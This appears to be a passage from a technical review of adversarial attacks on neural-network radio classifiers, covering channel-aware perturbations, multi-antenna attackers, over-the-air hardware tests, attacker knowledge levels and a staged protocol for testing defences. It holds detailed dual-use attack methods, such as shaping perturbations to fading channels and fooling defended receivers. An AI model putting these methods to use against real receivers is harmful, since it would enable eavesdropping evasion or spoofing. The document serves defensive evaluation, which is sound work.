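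A perturbation used for self-protection also raises the friendly receiver's bit error rate (the share of bits it gets wrong), which a direct-access test doesn't measure. BPSK can tolerate a lot of interference because its two signal points are far apart. At an SNR of 10 dB per symbol, a perturbation 8 dB below the signal reduced the eavesdropper's accuracy on BPSK to 20%, and the transmitter needed about 2 dB more power to keep the original bit error rate. Reducing the eavesdropper's accuracy to 0% took a perturbation only 4 dB below the signal and about 4 dB more transmit power.

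The sixteen points of QAM16 are much closer together. A perturbation 4 dB below the signal caused a bit error rate of about 16% at the friendly receiver even without noise, so it would often harm the friendly receiver more than the eavesdropper. FGSM does not account for these errors. An attack that included the bit error rate in its objective might find a better compromise.

Noise can also undo the perturbation's effect. For one BPSK signal, noise with half the perturbation's power was enough to restore the correct label on average. In the larger tests, noise made the attack less effective for three of the four modulations. With QAM16, a weak perturbation worked best when the eavesdropper received the signal clearly, for example from close by.

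### Attacks that allow for the channel

An attacker who knows the channel h_a can design the perturbation to account for it. Kim and colleagues simulated this as a third-party attack on VT-CNN2, using RML2016.10a at an SNR of 10 dB. They placed the attacker at ten times the reference distance, with γ = 2.7, Rayleigh fading and random shadowing by obstacles, and assumed the perturbation was synchronised with the signal. A perturbation that ignored the channel had almost no effect at low PNRs.

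An attacker with limited power does better to multiply each sample of the planned perturbation by its channel gain (strictly, by the gain's complex conjugate, which also corrects the phase) than to divide by it. Multiplying puts more power into the samples that get through best. Dividing makes the intended shape arrive, but wastes power on the samples that get through worst. For example, suppose the gradient of the classifier's loss is (1, 1), the channel passes the first sample in full and only a tenth of the second, and the attacker may transmit a perturbation of length 1. To first order, multiplying by the gain raises the loss by about 1.0, while dividing raises it by about 0.2.

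| Method | Transmitted | Received | Approximate rise in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by the gain | (0.10, 0.995) | (0.10, 0.10) | 0.2 |
| Multiply by the gain | (0.995, 0.10) | (0.995, 0.01) | 1.0 |

The received perturbation no longer has the planned shape, but it does five times as much damage. Multiplying also worked better than dividing in the simulations, and it did best when the attacker accepted any wrong label instead of choosing one of the ten in advance.

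Knowing the channel also lets an attacker choose the right power, which accounts for part of the advantage in Sinha and Soysal's comparison. Their channel-aware attacker raised its transmit power to make up for the distance, while the attacker who ignored the channel did not. A comparison at equal received power would show how much of the advantage comes from the shape of the perturbation alone. Kim and colleagues don't say whether they measure the PNR at the attacker or at the receiver, and at that distance the two differ by 27 dB under the standard path-loss formula.

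Real attackers seldom know the exact signal in advance, so Kim and colleagues computed perturbations for 40 signals collected earlier and combined them into one meant to work on any signal. One method took the first principal component of these perturbations, as Sadeghi and Larsson had done. Another used a variational autoencoder, a network that learns a compact description of its training examples and can generate new examples from it. An attacker who used the autoencoder and knew the exact channel, but not the signal, did more damage than one who knew the exact signal but only the channel's statistics.

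The attacker with only channel statistics draws many random channels, computes a perturbation for each, and takes the first principal component of those perturbations. This resembles EOT, but it finds what the perturbations have in common instead of directly maximising the average loss. EOT might do better, so these results may understate what an attacker with limited knowledge could achieve.

In a further test, the attacker did not know the classifier either, and designed the attack on a substitute network. A substitute with the same design as the classifier, trained on different data, gave results close to those of the attacker who knew only the channel's statistics. When the substitute had one extra layer, the attack did no better at high perturbation-to-noise ratios than one that ignored the channel.

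### Several receivers and several antennas

A perturbation designed for one channel may not work through another. When Kim and colleagues attacked one of two receivers, the other was unaffected. A defender could therefore compare the labels from two receivers in different places. But an attacker who knows both channels can add the two receivers' gradients, each multiplied by its channel, to look for one perturbation that fools both. Kim and colleagues tested this attack, counting a success only when both receivers were wrong. Equal weights on the gradients worked best when the two channels had the same statistics. When the second channel's fading was more variable, weights of ⅔ and ⅓ worked better.

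Extra antennas help an attacker only if it uses them well. In *Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Antennas Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classifiers* (2020), Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues divided a fixed amount of power among several separate attackers, who didn't coordinate and could aim for different wrong labels. Together, they did no better than one attacker with all the power.

The next experiment gave a single attacker two antennas. Putting more power into the stronger channel worked only as well as using one antenna, and putting more into the weaker channel was worse. The best method by far was to send each sample from whichever antenna had the stronger channel, and adding more antennas improved it further.

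The method may have ranked poorly because it transmitted too little power. In the printed algorithm, the antennas' shares of the amplitude add up to 1, but power is proportional to the square of amplitude. Two equally good antennas would therefore each transmit a quarter of the permitted power, leaving half of it unused. Using all of it would make the received perturbation 3 dB stronger.

Switching antennas for every sample helps only if the better antenna keeps changing during the signal, which it usually wouldn't in 128 microseconds. At 2.4 GHz, an attacker walking at 1.5 metres a second shifts the frequency by about 12 Hz, which turns the phase by roughly half a degree in that time. The same antenna would then be best throughout. In the simulations, an attacker who picked one antenna for the whole signal did only slightly better than an attacker who had just one.

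### Is a file test a safe worst case?

Since radio attackers face these obstacles, it seems safe to treat a white-box test on files as the worst case. An attacker who can write any numbers into the classifier's input can do everything a radio attacker can, and more. Kim and colleagues describe their white-box attack as an upper bound for attackers with less information, and Flowers, Buehrer and Headley recommend direct access for studying the worst case.

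*Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (November 2025) makes the strongest claim, that its attacks give a "strict mathematical upper bound" on the disruption an attacker can cause. It tests networks that identify people or their activities from channel state information (CSI), a wifi receiver's measurements of how the surroundings have altered the signal. The attacks change these measurements after the receiver has extracted them. The paper's reason for attacking there is that gain control and synchronisation are "highly non-differentiable", so gradient methods can't calculate the worst radio attack.

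The claim is true of a perfect attack if every change that could arrive by radio is within the test's limit, because the most damaging change within the limit is then at least as bad as anything that could arrive. But the test measures only the most damaging change that its attack found. The result is a safe worst case only if the attack finds the most damaging change within the limit, the limit covers every change that could arrive by radio, and the deployed classifier behaves as it did on the files.

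The wifi study gives some evidence that even a careful attack can fail to find the worst perturbation. It used Auto-PGD with 100 steps and five random starts, first with only an energy limit, then with added constraints to make the perturbations more like real radio effects: smooth across neighbouring frequencies and over time, and consistent between antennas. The study sent nothing by radio. The table gives average success rates over five network designs and four perturbation limits.

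| Task and dataset | Energy limit only | With physical constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising activities, NTU-Fi (laboratory) | 53.5% | 27.1% |
| Recognising activities, CSI-Bench (homes and offices) | 75.4% | 19.3% |
| Identifying people, CSI-Bench | 2.2% | 5.4% |

The last row shouldn't be possible if the less restricted attack were perfect, because it could have used any of the constrained perturbations, which also had to stay within the energy limit. If both averages cover the same signals, it missed perturbations that the constrained attack found. The difference does show that the less restricted attack's measured rate wasn't an upper bound, but it is a poor guide to how large such misses usually are, because both rates are low and vary a lot between networks and limits.

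The falls in the other two rows may also be too large. The program smooths the perturbation again at every step, which can undo some of the attack's progress. An attack that computed its gradient through the smoothing might succeed more often within the same constraints. The paper concludes that unconstrained attacks greatly overestimate what is possible by radio. This is plausible, but the results don't separate the effect of the physical constraints from the effect of a weaker search.

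FGSM can miss a more effective perturbation that is within its limit. For one QAM16 signal, Flowers, Buehrer and Headley found that a strong perturbation was less effective than a weaker one. The larger limit also allowed the weaker perturbation, but FGSM couldn't produce it because its single step always uses the full limit.

A receiver is hard to differentiate, so a tester can't easily run PGD through the whole radio. This doesn't support the upper-bound claim either, because an attacker might still use BPDA, replacing the gain control with a smooth approximation in the backward pass, or try many perturbations and keep those that work.

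Testing a defence at perturbation-to-noise ratios (PNRs) up to 0 dB doesn't cover an attacker who moves closer to the receiver. With a path-loss exponent of γ = 2.7, halving the distance at the same transmit power raises the PNR by about 8 dB.

Some attacks also use little energy to cause a large change in the recorded numbers. Many receivers estimate a signal's phase from a short known sequence at its start and use that estimate to correct all the later samples. Interfering with only that sequence takes little energy, but the resulting error carries over to the whole signal. An error of 20° moves the received vector by 35% of its length, which exceeds the test's limit of 30% at an SNR of 10 dB and a PNR of 0 dB. The classifier may cope well with such a rotation, but the test wouldn't have included it.

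The wifi study treats changes of this kind as covered, because multiplying a signal by α is the same as adding (α − 1) times the signal. But the added part must still fit within the limit. Multiplying by 1.5 adds 50% of the signal's length, and the study's 10 dB limit allows only 32%. The study cites earlier work in which an attacker altered the start of wifi transmissions to corrupt the receiver's channel estimate.

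Radio transmission can weaken the attack, but the classifier may also perform worse than it did on stored signals. Suppose that the correct label leads by 0.8 there and the worst perturbation lowers that lead by 0.7, so the attack fails. In the deployed receiver, the channel might reduce the perturbation's effect to 0.5, while an unfamiliar filter and a frequency offset outside the training range reduce the lead to 0.4. The attack would then succeed despite being weaker, because its effect exceeds the lead.

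Detectors are especially sensitive to such differences because they rely on thresholds. Zhang and colleagues, for example, used clean signals from the dataset to set the autoencoder-based detector's threshold for reconstruction error. Raising the receiver's gain by 1 dB increases the signal's energy by 26%. If the receiver doesn't rescale its samples and the error rises in proportion, many more clean signals will set off the alarm. The operator could raise the threshold by 26% to stop these false alarms, but whenever the gain returned to normal, an attacker's signal could exceed the original threshold by up to 26% without being detected.

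## What have tests on real radio hardware found?

Several teams have tested attacks with real radios, but readers can easily misjudge how much of the attack went over the air. In some experiments, the radios sent and received only the clean signal, and the testers later added the perturbation to the recording in software. In others, the testers transmitted the perturbation too.

### Imitating another radio

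*Hacking the Waveform* (Restuccia, D'Oro and colleagues, 2020) describes an early hardware experiment on radio fingerprinting, which identifies individual transmitters by small flaws in their circuits. Five software-defined radios of the same model sent the same wifi signal to a receiver through antennas hung from an office ceiling. A neural network identified the transmitting radio correctly 59% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

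The test used five other radios to impersonate the originals. When they sent their own signals, the network classified them as their assigned targets 20% of the time, which is no better than chance. When they replayed recordings of the originals, the rate rose only to 30%. Restuccia and colleagues attribute this to the channel. The channel probably did weaken the attack, but a replayed signal also picks up the flaws of the radio that recorded it and the radio that resends it. Those could matter just as much to a network that identifies radios by their circuit flaws.

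The paper's main attack, FIRNet, did much better. It passes the attacker's signal through a short filter, which replaces each sample with a weighted sum of that sample and the ones before it. Training adjusts the weights until the classifier attributes the signal to the chosen radio. With a tight limit on the weights, the classifier gave every signal the same label. A looser limit raised the success rate to 79%, and an even looser limit with 20 weights raised it to 97%. The classifier had recognised the genuine radios only 59% of the time, so the imitations passed more often than the real radios did. This can happen because an attack can exaggerate the features a classifier relies on.

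In FIRNet's design, the attacker transmits each filtered signal and observes the classifier's output. Restuccia and colleagues don't make clear whether the radios did this in the experiment, and the difference could change the result completely. A wifi receiver uses a known sequence in each packet to estimate the channel, then undoes the channel's effect. A short filter alters a signal much as a channel does, so if the attacker filtered whole packets, including the known sequence, the receiver should remove most of the filter's effect before classification. But if the program applied the filter to samples that the receiver had already corrected, the filter's effect would remain.

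FIRNet's attacker has a similar gap in knowledge. It sees only output probabilities, but training by gradient descent requires knowing how those probabilities change with each filter weight. An attacker could estimate this from many trial transmissions, though the paper doesn't describe doing so. The 97% is therefore weak evidence of how well a live black-box attack would work, and the 30% from replay is the safer figure.

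The paper's results on modulation classification come from simulation. A white-box attacker designed one short waveform and repeated it over every signal from RadioML 2018.01A. This reduced accuracy from 60% to about 20% without fading, and to about 30% through a simulated fading channel with little path loss. A shorter version, *Generalized Wireless Adversarial Deep Learning* (2020), contains only white-box tests on stored signals.

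### Perturbations sent in real time

In *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications Deep Neural Networks*, Sandler, Relich and colleagues (2022) transmitted perturbations against a modulation classifier. A modern radio may handle ten million samples a second, and PGD is too slow for this because it needs many gradient calculations for each signal. They instead prepared one perturbation for each modulation in advance. Each transmitter then only has to add the perturbation that matches the modulation it is using.

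To build such a perturbation, the program takes random training signals, computes a perturbation for each and adds these together, keeping the total within a length limit. Before each step it rotates the signal's phase by a random angle, which Sandler and colleagues found crucial on a real channel. The random rotation serves roughly the same purpose as EOT.

The perturbations were computed on the classifier under test, so this was a white-box attack. One software-defined radio transmitted at 5 GHz to another, at distances from 4 to 16 feet (1.2 to 4.9 metres). Most tests had a clear line of sight, but one at 16 feet didn't. The signals came from RadioML 2018.01A, and all had an SNR above 25 dB. A cable joined the two radios' clocks, which removed any frequency mismatch.

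At 4 feet, accuracy was lower than in simulation, by 5.4% on clean signals and 3.7% on perturbed ones, so transmission hadn't weakened the attack. In a second set of signals, neither random noise of the same power nor a shuffled version of the perturbation did much harm, so the perturbation's shape mattered, not just its power.

Increasing the distance from 4 to 16 feet weakened the received signal by 11.8 dB but changed accuracy by less than 1%. The test was less demanding than it sounds because the signal and the perturbation left the same antenna and faded together, so their relative strength stayed the same. The loss is also close to the 12 dB expected in free space, which suggests a fairly gentle channel.

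Noise might have been a harder obstacle. In simulation, with enough added noise, the prepared perturbations did no more harm than the noise alone. PGD, which tailors a perturbation to each signal, still worked when the noise was as strong as the perturbation. The radio tests used only very clean signals, so they provide little evidence about the effect of noise. In a separate test of decoding errors, the perturbation was 14 dB below the signal. With an SNR above 25 dB, the perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR) would then be over 11 dB, far above the 0 dB at which Sadeghi and Larsson considered a perturbation more or less imperceptible.

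The decoding test used signals whose bits were known in advance, unlike those in the RadioML collections. The perturbation raised the average share of wrong bits by less than 1% compared with equally strong random noise. If a transmitter used the perturbation to hide from an eavesdropper, its intended receiver would get about as many bits wrong as it would with ordinary noise.

### A separate attacker

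Sandler and colleagues also sent the perturbation from a separate radio, with random delays so that it wasn't aligned with the signal. The perturbation lost only a moderate amount of its effect. Flowers, Buehrer and Headley had left this "cover" attack for later work. It could let one well-equipped drone, for example, hide the signals of a whole swarm.

The team had only two radios, so one both transmitted and received the wanted signal, through separate antennas, while the other sent the perturbation. If the cable still joined the radios' clocks, the attacker's frequency matched the receiver's, which wouldn't happen in a real attack. At 5 GHz, a mismatch of one part per million is 5 kHz. At ten million samples a second, that would rotate the perturbation's phase by about half a turn over the classifier's 1,024 samples. The random phases used to prepare the perturbation don't account for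 this rotation, because each stays fixed for a whole signal.

The test shows that an attack can succeed when the timing is unknown, but not that it can succeed when the frequency is unknown too. The team didn't test any defence.

*Exploring Practical Vulnerabilities of Machine Learning-based Wireless Systems* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presents RAFA, a hardware attack that addresses both the lack of synchronisation and the effect of the channel. According to *CS598 Lecture22 Scribe*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Illinois, RAFA worked against FIRE, a communication system, and DLoc, a system that locates devices. Neither is a modulation classifier. As a defence, the notes suggest running RAFA before deployment, adding the problems it finds to the dataset, and then training the model. This probably has the same weakness as adversarial training on a stored set of perturbations.

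In *Magmaw*, Chang, Sun and colleagues (2023) designed universal perturbations to attack systems in which machine learning optimises the transmitter and receiver together. A team including Yingying Chen of Rutgers University attacked wifi sensing by subtly changing the start of each packet. This distorts the receiver's channel measurements, which can mislead the sensing network while ordinary communication continues.

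### Real recordings, software attacks

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also describe their attacks as practical, but they didn't transmit any perturbations. Over five months, they recorded packets from 20 devices that use LoRa, a low-power radio system for sensors. The devices stood two metres from the receiver with a clear line of sight. Networks trained on ten of the devices identified them with over 92% accuracy.

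The researchers then added perturbations in software, in what they call "digital attacks". They changed the network's input directly, rather than the I/Q samples. This input was a spectrogram, a picture of the signal's frequencies over time, which the receiver had processed to reduce the channel's influence. A radio attacker would need a waveform that produces the same change after all the processing, and there may be no such waveform.

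Within those limits, the study thoroughly tests attackers with incomplete knowledge of the target. In the hardest test, the simulated attacker had a different set of devices and a different type of network from the target's, and had to detect each packet before interfering. A LoRa packet starts with eight identical sections, each lasting about a millisecond with these settings. The attacker used two of them to synchronise and then lost up to another millisecond, so the perturbation covered roughly 63–75% of this opening part. It still made the target network misidentify 81.7% of packets.

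The perturbation was 18 dB weaker than the signal, but Ma and colleagues define that ratio on the processed input, so it doesn't translate directly into transmitted power. Random noise of the same strength fooled the network less than 1% of the time.

A perturbation that caused one network to make errors on 83.8% of packets from an August day worked about as well on recordings from December and January. An attacker might therefore be able to prepare a perturbation once and keep using it, provided it also works when transmitted. The study did not test any defences.

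### A defended transformer

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robust ViT-based Automatic Modulation Recognition in Practical Deep Learning-based Wireless Systems*, tested a defence against a transmitted attack. Their classifier is a vision transformer that takes the I/Q samples and two tables computed from them. One table compares different stretches of the signal, and the other shows how its frequencies change over time.

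They trained it on their own recordings, which contain over 30 million samples in 21 classes. Eleven classes are the modulations in RML2016.10a, nine come from wifi, ZigBee and Bluetooth, and the last is background noise. They recorded at 2.36 GHz in a hallway, in a room without a line of sight to the transmitter, and outdoors. The transmitter was 5, 10 or 15 metres from the receiver and used four power levels, from 0.1 to about 3 milliwatts.

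Li and colleagues consider the two RadioML datasets too faulty for a convincing test. They show, for example, that some supposedly clear analogue signals in RML2016.10a are nearly flat lines. The classifier VT-CNN2 reached 54.17% accuracy on RML2016.10a and 88.64% on the new recordings. Faulty examples may explain part of this gap, but the new data, though real, may also be much easier to classify. RML2016.10a includes signals a hundred times weaker than the noise, and the new recordings probably contain nothing comparable. In free space, even the weakest transmission would reach a receiver 15 metres away at roughly 20 dB above the noise in a 20 MHz channel.

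The defence is adversarial training with a perturbation limit that follows the background noise. The program first computes a perturbation **p′** and adds up the squares of its values to get its energy, E_p. It does the same for recorded noise to get E_n, then rescales the perturbation:

**p** = √(E_n / E_p) · **p′**

If the perturbation has four times the noise's energy, for example, every value is halved. The largest value in **p** then becomes the limit for each number in the PGD attack used for training. The idea is that a much stronger perturbation would be easy to notice and a much weaker one would do little to train the network.

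This training did better than *SafeAMC*'s on the same transformer. Under 20 steps of PGD, accuracy was 71.20% compared with 66.32% in the hallway, and 67.51% compared with 62.39% outdoors. Part of the lead could come from training with perturbations that matched the size of those in the test.

The paper's two headline figures, 94.17% accuracy without an attack and 71.2% under attack, both come from recordings and seem to describe different networks. The 94.17% was measured before adversarial training and applies only to the outdoor tests at the lowest transmit power. The 71.2% is for the adversarially trained network, with the perturbation added in software. Li and colleagues don't report that network's accuracy on clean signals. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy in *SafeAMC*'s tests, so one network may not achieve both figures.

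### The live attack

For the live test, Li and colleagues computed a perturbation for each class using the adversarially trained network. One software-defined radio transmitted the perturbations while another radio sent signals to the receiver. The researchers recorded the combined signals as a new dataset and classified them. Only the last column of the table shows results with a transmitted perturbation.

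| Place | Ordinary training, no attack | Ordinary training, software attack | Adversarial training, software attack | Adversarial training, transmitted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoors | 92.57% | 5.31% | 67.51% | 20.97% |
| Hallway | 81.67% | 6.94% | 71.20% | 49.37% |
| Room, no line of sight | 83.59% | 6.13% | 67.87% | 50.59% |

The paper's discussion mentions indoor accuracy above 70% on unseen attacked signals, but the live indoor results are about 50%. Random guessing among 21 classes would give about 5%.

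Accuracy was lower in the live test, which is odd because radio transmission should weaken the attack. One explanation is that the live perturbation was stronger than the ones in software. Li and colleagues say they chose the attacker's power and distance carefully, but don't report either value.

Another possible explanation for the low accuracy is that the signals were unfamiliar. The team had already tested this without an attack, by training on recordings from some places and testing on others. Average accuracy was 57.59% when the transmit powers and distances stayed the same and 55.29% when they changed too. The indoor live results are only a few points below these averages, so the attack might have caused little of the accuracy loss indoors.

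This explanation fits the outdoor result less well. A network trained only on indoor recordings still got 70–73% of unattacked outdoor signals right. Li and colleagues attribute the live figure of 20.97% to outdoor conditions such as wind, temperature and humidity, but their own figures suggest that outdoor signals are comparatively easy for a network trained elsewhere to recognise. A stronger perturbation seems at least as likely a cause. Running the same test with the attacker's radio switched off would have separated the two causes.

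The paper also concludes that the defended transformer outperforms the undefended one by 2.95 to 7.25 times. These figures come from comparing the defended transformer under the transmitted attack with the undefended one under the software attack. The paper reports no transmitted attack on the undefended transformer, which might have kept much more than 5–7% accuracy in the same conditions. The live test therefore doesn't measure how much adversarial training helped.

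The attack targeted the adversarially trained network, which is the whole defence, so it was adaptive in one important way. But Li and colleagues don't describe any allowance for the radio path, such as averaging over random phases and delays, or any way to align the perturbation with the signal. Random phases mattered a lot in Sandler and colleagues' results, so a stronger live attack could well exist. The live figures might underestimate the transformer's robustness because the signals were unfamiliar, or overestimate it because the attack was weak.

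The test also covered just three places, with one accuracy figure for each. There is no breakdown by power, distance or modulation, and no comparison with random noise of equal strength.

### Adaptive attacks through the air

Of the experiments on classifiers described here, only the live test by Li and colleagues combined a defence, a perturbation computed against that defence and a real transmission. The published tests of the detectors, denoisers and smoothed classifiers in earlier sections did not combine all three.

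*Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classification* (2026) reports that its attack withstood several defences. A backdoor attacker interferes with a network's training so that a chosen feature in a signal later triggers a wrong label. Such an attack doesn't test whether a defended classifier can resist perturbations designed after training.

| Test | Task | Perturbation transmitted? | Designed against a defence? | Result |
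|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restuccia and colleagues, replay | Identifying radios | Yes (replayed signals) | No defence | 30% accepted as the target; chance is 20% |
| Restuccia and colleagues, FIRNet | Identifying radios | Unclear | No defence | 97% accepted as the target |
| Restuccia and colleagues, repeated waveform | Modulation | No | No defence | Accuracy cut from 60% to about 20% without fading |
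| Sandler and colleagues, same transmitter | Modulation | Yes | No defence | About as damaging as in simulation |
| Sandler and colleagues, separate transmitter | Modulation | Yes | No defence | Moderately less damaging |
| Ma and colleagues | Identifying radios | No | No defence | 81.7% of packets misidentified |
| Li and colleagues, software attack | Modulation | No | Yes | 68–71% accuracy |
| Li and colleagues, live attack | Modulation | Yes | Yes, but with no stated allowance for the channel | 21–51% accuracy |

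## What should be tested before a defended classifier is deployed?

A tester has to decide which attacker to imitate before choosing an attack program. An attacker who knows every weight in the model is the hardest to resist, but may be rare. A defence that works only against attackers who know nothing about the model could fail as soon as someone leaks it or captures a receiver.

### What an attacker loses by knowing less

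In *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Based Classifiers of Wireless Signals*, Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler (2024), a different team from the one behind AiTViT, measured how much this knowledge matters. One of their targets was a recurrent network, which reads samples in order and carries information forward. The network distinguished simulated wifi, 4G and 5G signals with about 91% accuracy at an SNR of 15 dB.

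The attacker trained a substitute network and computed FGSM perturbations on it. The perturbation stayed at about 6% of the signal's power as the substitute became less and less like the target.

| What the attacker knows about the network | How the substitute differs | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | Not at all | 12.82% |
| The full design, but not the weights | Different random starting weights | 19.69% |
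| The number, type and order of layers | Different layer sizes | 34.78% |
| Only that it is recurrent | One layer fewer | 35.56% |
| Nothing | A convolutional network | 48.35% |

Guessing among three classes would give about 33% accuracy, so an attacker who knew only the type of network could make the classifier nearly useless. An attacker who did not know even that still removed almost half its accuracy. In all of these tests, however, the attacker seems to have still had the defender's training data.

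With weak FGSM perturbations, attackers who knew most of VT-CNN2's design did nearly as much damage as those who knew everything. Knowledge mattered more when Zhang and colleagues attacked VT-CNN2 with DeepFool, using RML2016.10a signals at 16 dB. Accuracy fell to 17.32% when the attacker had full knowledge of the network. When the attacker instead computed the perturbations on a substitute network that differed only in its random starting weights, accuracy was 43.70%, with almost the same perturbation power. An attacker who knew nothing about the network left 63.23%. DeepFool's perturbations are only just large enough to change the substitute's answer, so they transfer poorly to the target network.

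So how well secrecy protects a classifier depends partly on the attack. Zhang and colleagues also appear to have used one substitute at a time. An attacker could train ten substitutes and look for a perturbation that fools all of them, so the accuracy measured against less informed attackers is also an upper bound.

### Do real attackers have full knowledge?

Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* that researchers make their tests too easy for attackers. Reviewers expect a defence to survive someone with unlimited access to the model, but rarely ask how that person got access. If an attacker has already broken into the computer that holds the model, the break-in is a bigger problem than adversarial perturbations. Testing a model in isolation also leaves out the passwords, logs and people responding to alarms that are part of a real system.

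Some evidence suggests that attackers prefer simpler methods. Eykholt and colleagues cite *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), which looked at a system that detects fraudulent web pages. Attackers had altered some pages to fool it, using blurring, cropping and misspelling rather than any published attack algorithm. In *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), Apruzzese and colleagues report that they could not identify any real attacker who had used gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats this point for attacks on computer networks and adds that defences against gradient attacks take a lot of resources for little benefit.

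The absence of known attacks is weaker evidence that they are rare in radio than it would be in other fields. An eavesdropper who mislabels a signal may never find out, and an army that discovered such an attack would have good reason to keep quiet.

Eykholt and colleagues also tested whether a defender could notice an attacker probing the model. Their monitor compared each new image with the previous 50, because an attack normally sends many near-identical images. It detected 93 of 100 PGD attacks on an adversarially trained classifier. When the attacker sent 35 unrelated images between attack steps, the monitor still detected 75, but with longer gaps almost every attack succeeded.

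This kind of monitoring helps only if the attacker has to send trial inputs to the defended system. An attacker with a copy of the model, or a good substitute, can run all the trials offline. A radio attacker may have to work this way, because they can't see the labels that an eavesdropper's receiver assigns. Without those labels, they can't use attacks that depend on the receiver's outputs, but they can still use the substitute attacks in the table.

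The main reply to the realism argument is that secrecy is not a property of the defence. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* applies Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should remain secure even if everything about it is public except a small secret, such as a key. The secret should be easy to replace after a leak, and an attacker should not be able to extract it by querying the system.

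A network's weights are a poor secret by this standard. The defender could replace leaked weights by retraining the same design from a new random start. An attacker with the old weights would then be in the situation shown in the table's second row, where the attack still cut accuracy to 19.69%. Leaks also happen. Eykholt and colleagues describe how a badly configured server at Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, exposed source code and credentials that could have let an outsider download information about its models. A radio receiver may also be captured, resold or copied by a former employee.

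Tests that give the attacker full knowledge of the system are useful for finding weaknesses in the defence, and tests that give the attacker less knowledge help estimate the risk from particular attackers. Suppose a receiver keeps 20% accuracy against an attacker with full knowledge and 70% against one with only a substitute model. The extra 50 percentage points depend on secrecy, so the operator needs a plan in case the system's details leak.

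### From a written claim to a working receiver

Testing can proceed in seven stages, each of which can expose problems that the earlier ones can't.

Testing should start with a written threat model that states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Writing it may reveal that the planned tests cover the wrong attacker. For example, an operator may not mind if the receiver confuses QAM16 with QAM64, but may care a lot if it labels a hostile data link as a broadcast. An average over all errors would hide this difference.

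The threat model should state the attacker's power at the receiver. Suppose an attacker transmits a tenth of a watt at 2.4 GHz, about as much as a wifi router, from a kilometre away with a clear line of sight and simple antennas. The path loss is about 100 dB, so the received power is −80 dBm (decibels relative to a milliwatt). Typical receiver noise in a 1 MHz channel is about −108 dBm, which gives a perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR) of 28 dB. The common test limit of 0 dB describes an attacker who wants to stay hidden or has a much worse path, and anyone who uses that limit should justify the choice in the threat model.

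The next stage is an adaptive digital attack on the full receiver, including every filter, detector and denoiser. This can reveal that the defence only worked because earlier attacks weren't designed to beat it. The test is easy to get wrong. Zhang and colleagues, for example, propose a defence that estimates the strength of the perturbation and then passes the signal to a classifier trained for that strength. They report an improvement of up to 50% even against an attacker with "perfect knowledge". But in their description, the attacker steals the network before the defender retrains it, so the perturbations seem to target the undefended version. An adaptive attacker would also take the strength estimator into account and might try to make it pick the wrong classifier.

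The tester should also repeat the digital attack at the same power, giving the attacker less knowledge of the classifier each time, as in the table. If an attack computed on a substitute model does more damage than one computed on the real weights, that would be a warning sign of gradient masking.

Testers should next use simulated channels, which can show whether an attack survives an unknown delay, phase and path, and whether the classifier stays accurate under those conditions without an attack. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, shifting an FGSM perturbation by a single sample made it noticeably weaker against the protocol classifier. Against VT-CNN2, a weak perturbation shifted by more than ten samples did about as much harm as random noise of equal power. However, Zhang and colleagues computed these perturbations for perfect timing, so a tester should repeat the attack using EOT with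 random delays.

The tester can then connect real radios by cable, using attenuators to set the power of the signal and the perturbation separately. The cable keeps the path fixed, while the radios add the effects of amplifiers, converters and automatic gain control, as well as frequency errors if the attacker's radio runs on its own clock. If the result differs from a simulation of the same path, the cause must be either the hardware or a mistake in the simulation.

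Over-the-air tests can reveal whether a defence depends on particular radios or rooms. The tester should choose devices, places and days that the designer didn't use to train the network or set a detector's threshold. At each place, the tester should run the defended and undefended classifiers with the attacker switched off, with a perturbation designed for that classifier, and with random noise of the same power as the perturbation. The live test by Li and colleagues lacked several of these comparisons.

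After that, independent attackers should try to break the receiver. They can find mistakes that come from the designer's assumptions, as outsiders did with many image defences. They need the code, the weights and enough time, and the two sides should agree in advance on what counts as success.

The final stage is to monitor the classifier in use, which can reveal new equipment, gradual changes in the signals, and attacks that the earlier tests didn't include. The operator could store a random sample of signals, have experts label them later, and compare those labels with the classifier's. A change in how often each modulation appears is also worth investigating, though it could just mean that a new transmitter has arrived nearby. The tests need to be repeated whenever the filter, gain setting or weights change.

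| Stage | What to report |
|---|---|
| Written threat model | The attacker's aim, knowledge, distance, time and number of attempts; the SNR and PNR at the receiver |
| Adaptive digital attack | Accuracy without an attack; accuracy for each power and modulation, counted signal by signal; missed attacks and false alarms; steps, restarts, code and weights |
| Simulated channels | The range of delays, phases and fading; what the attacker knows about them; the effect of equally strong noise |
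| Cabled radios | Radio models, clocks, gain settings and measured power; differences from the simulation |
| Over-the-air tests | Separate results for each device, place and day; results with the attacker off; results for the undefended classifier |
| Independent attackers | Their access, working hours and computing power; attacks that failed as well as those that worked |
| Monitoring in use | Alarms per day; the share that proved real; accuracy on the stored sample; every change to the receiver |

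### What 300 failed attacks can prove

Suppose a tester transmits 300 perturbations and none of them fools the receiver. If the attack's true success rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting it equal to 5% gives the 95% upper limit:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

If no trial succeeds, the upper limit on the success rate is about 3 divided by the number of trials. A rate above that limit would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a success.

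A 1% attack success rate may still be too high, because an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

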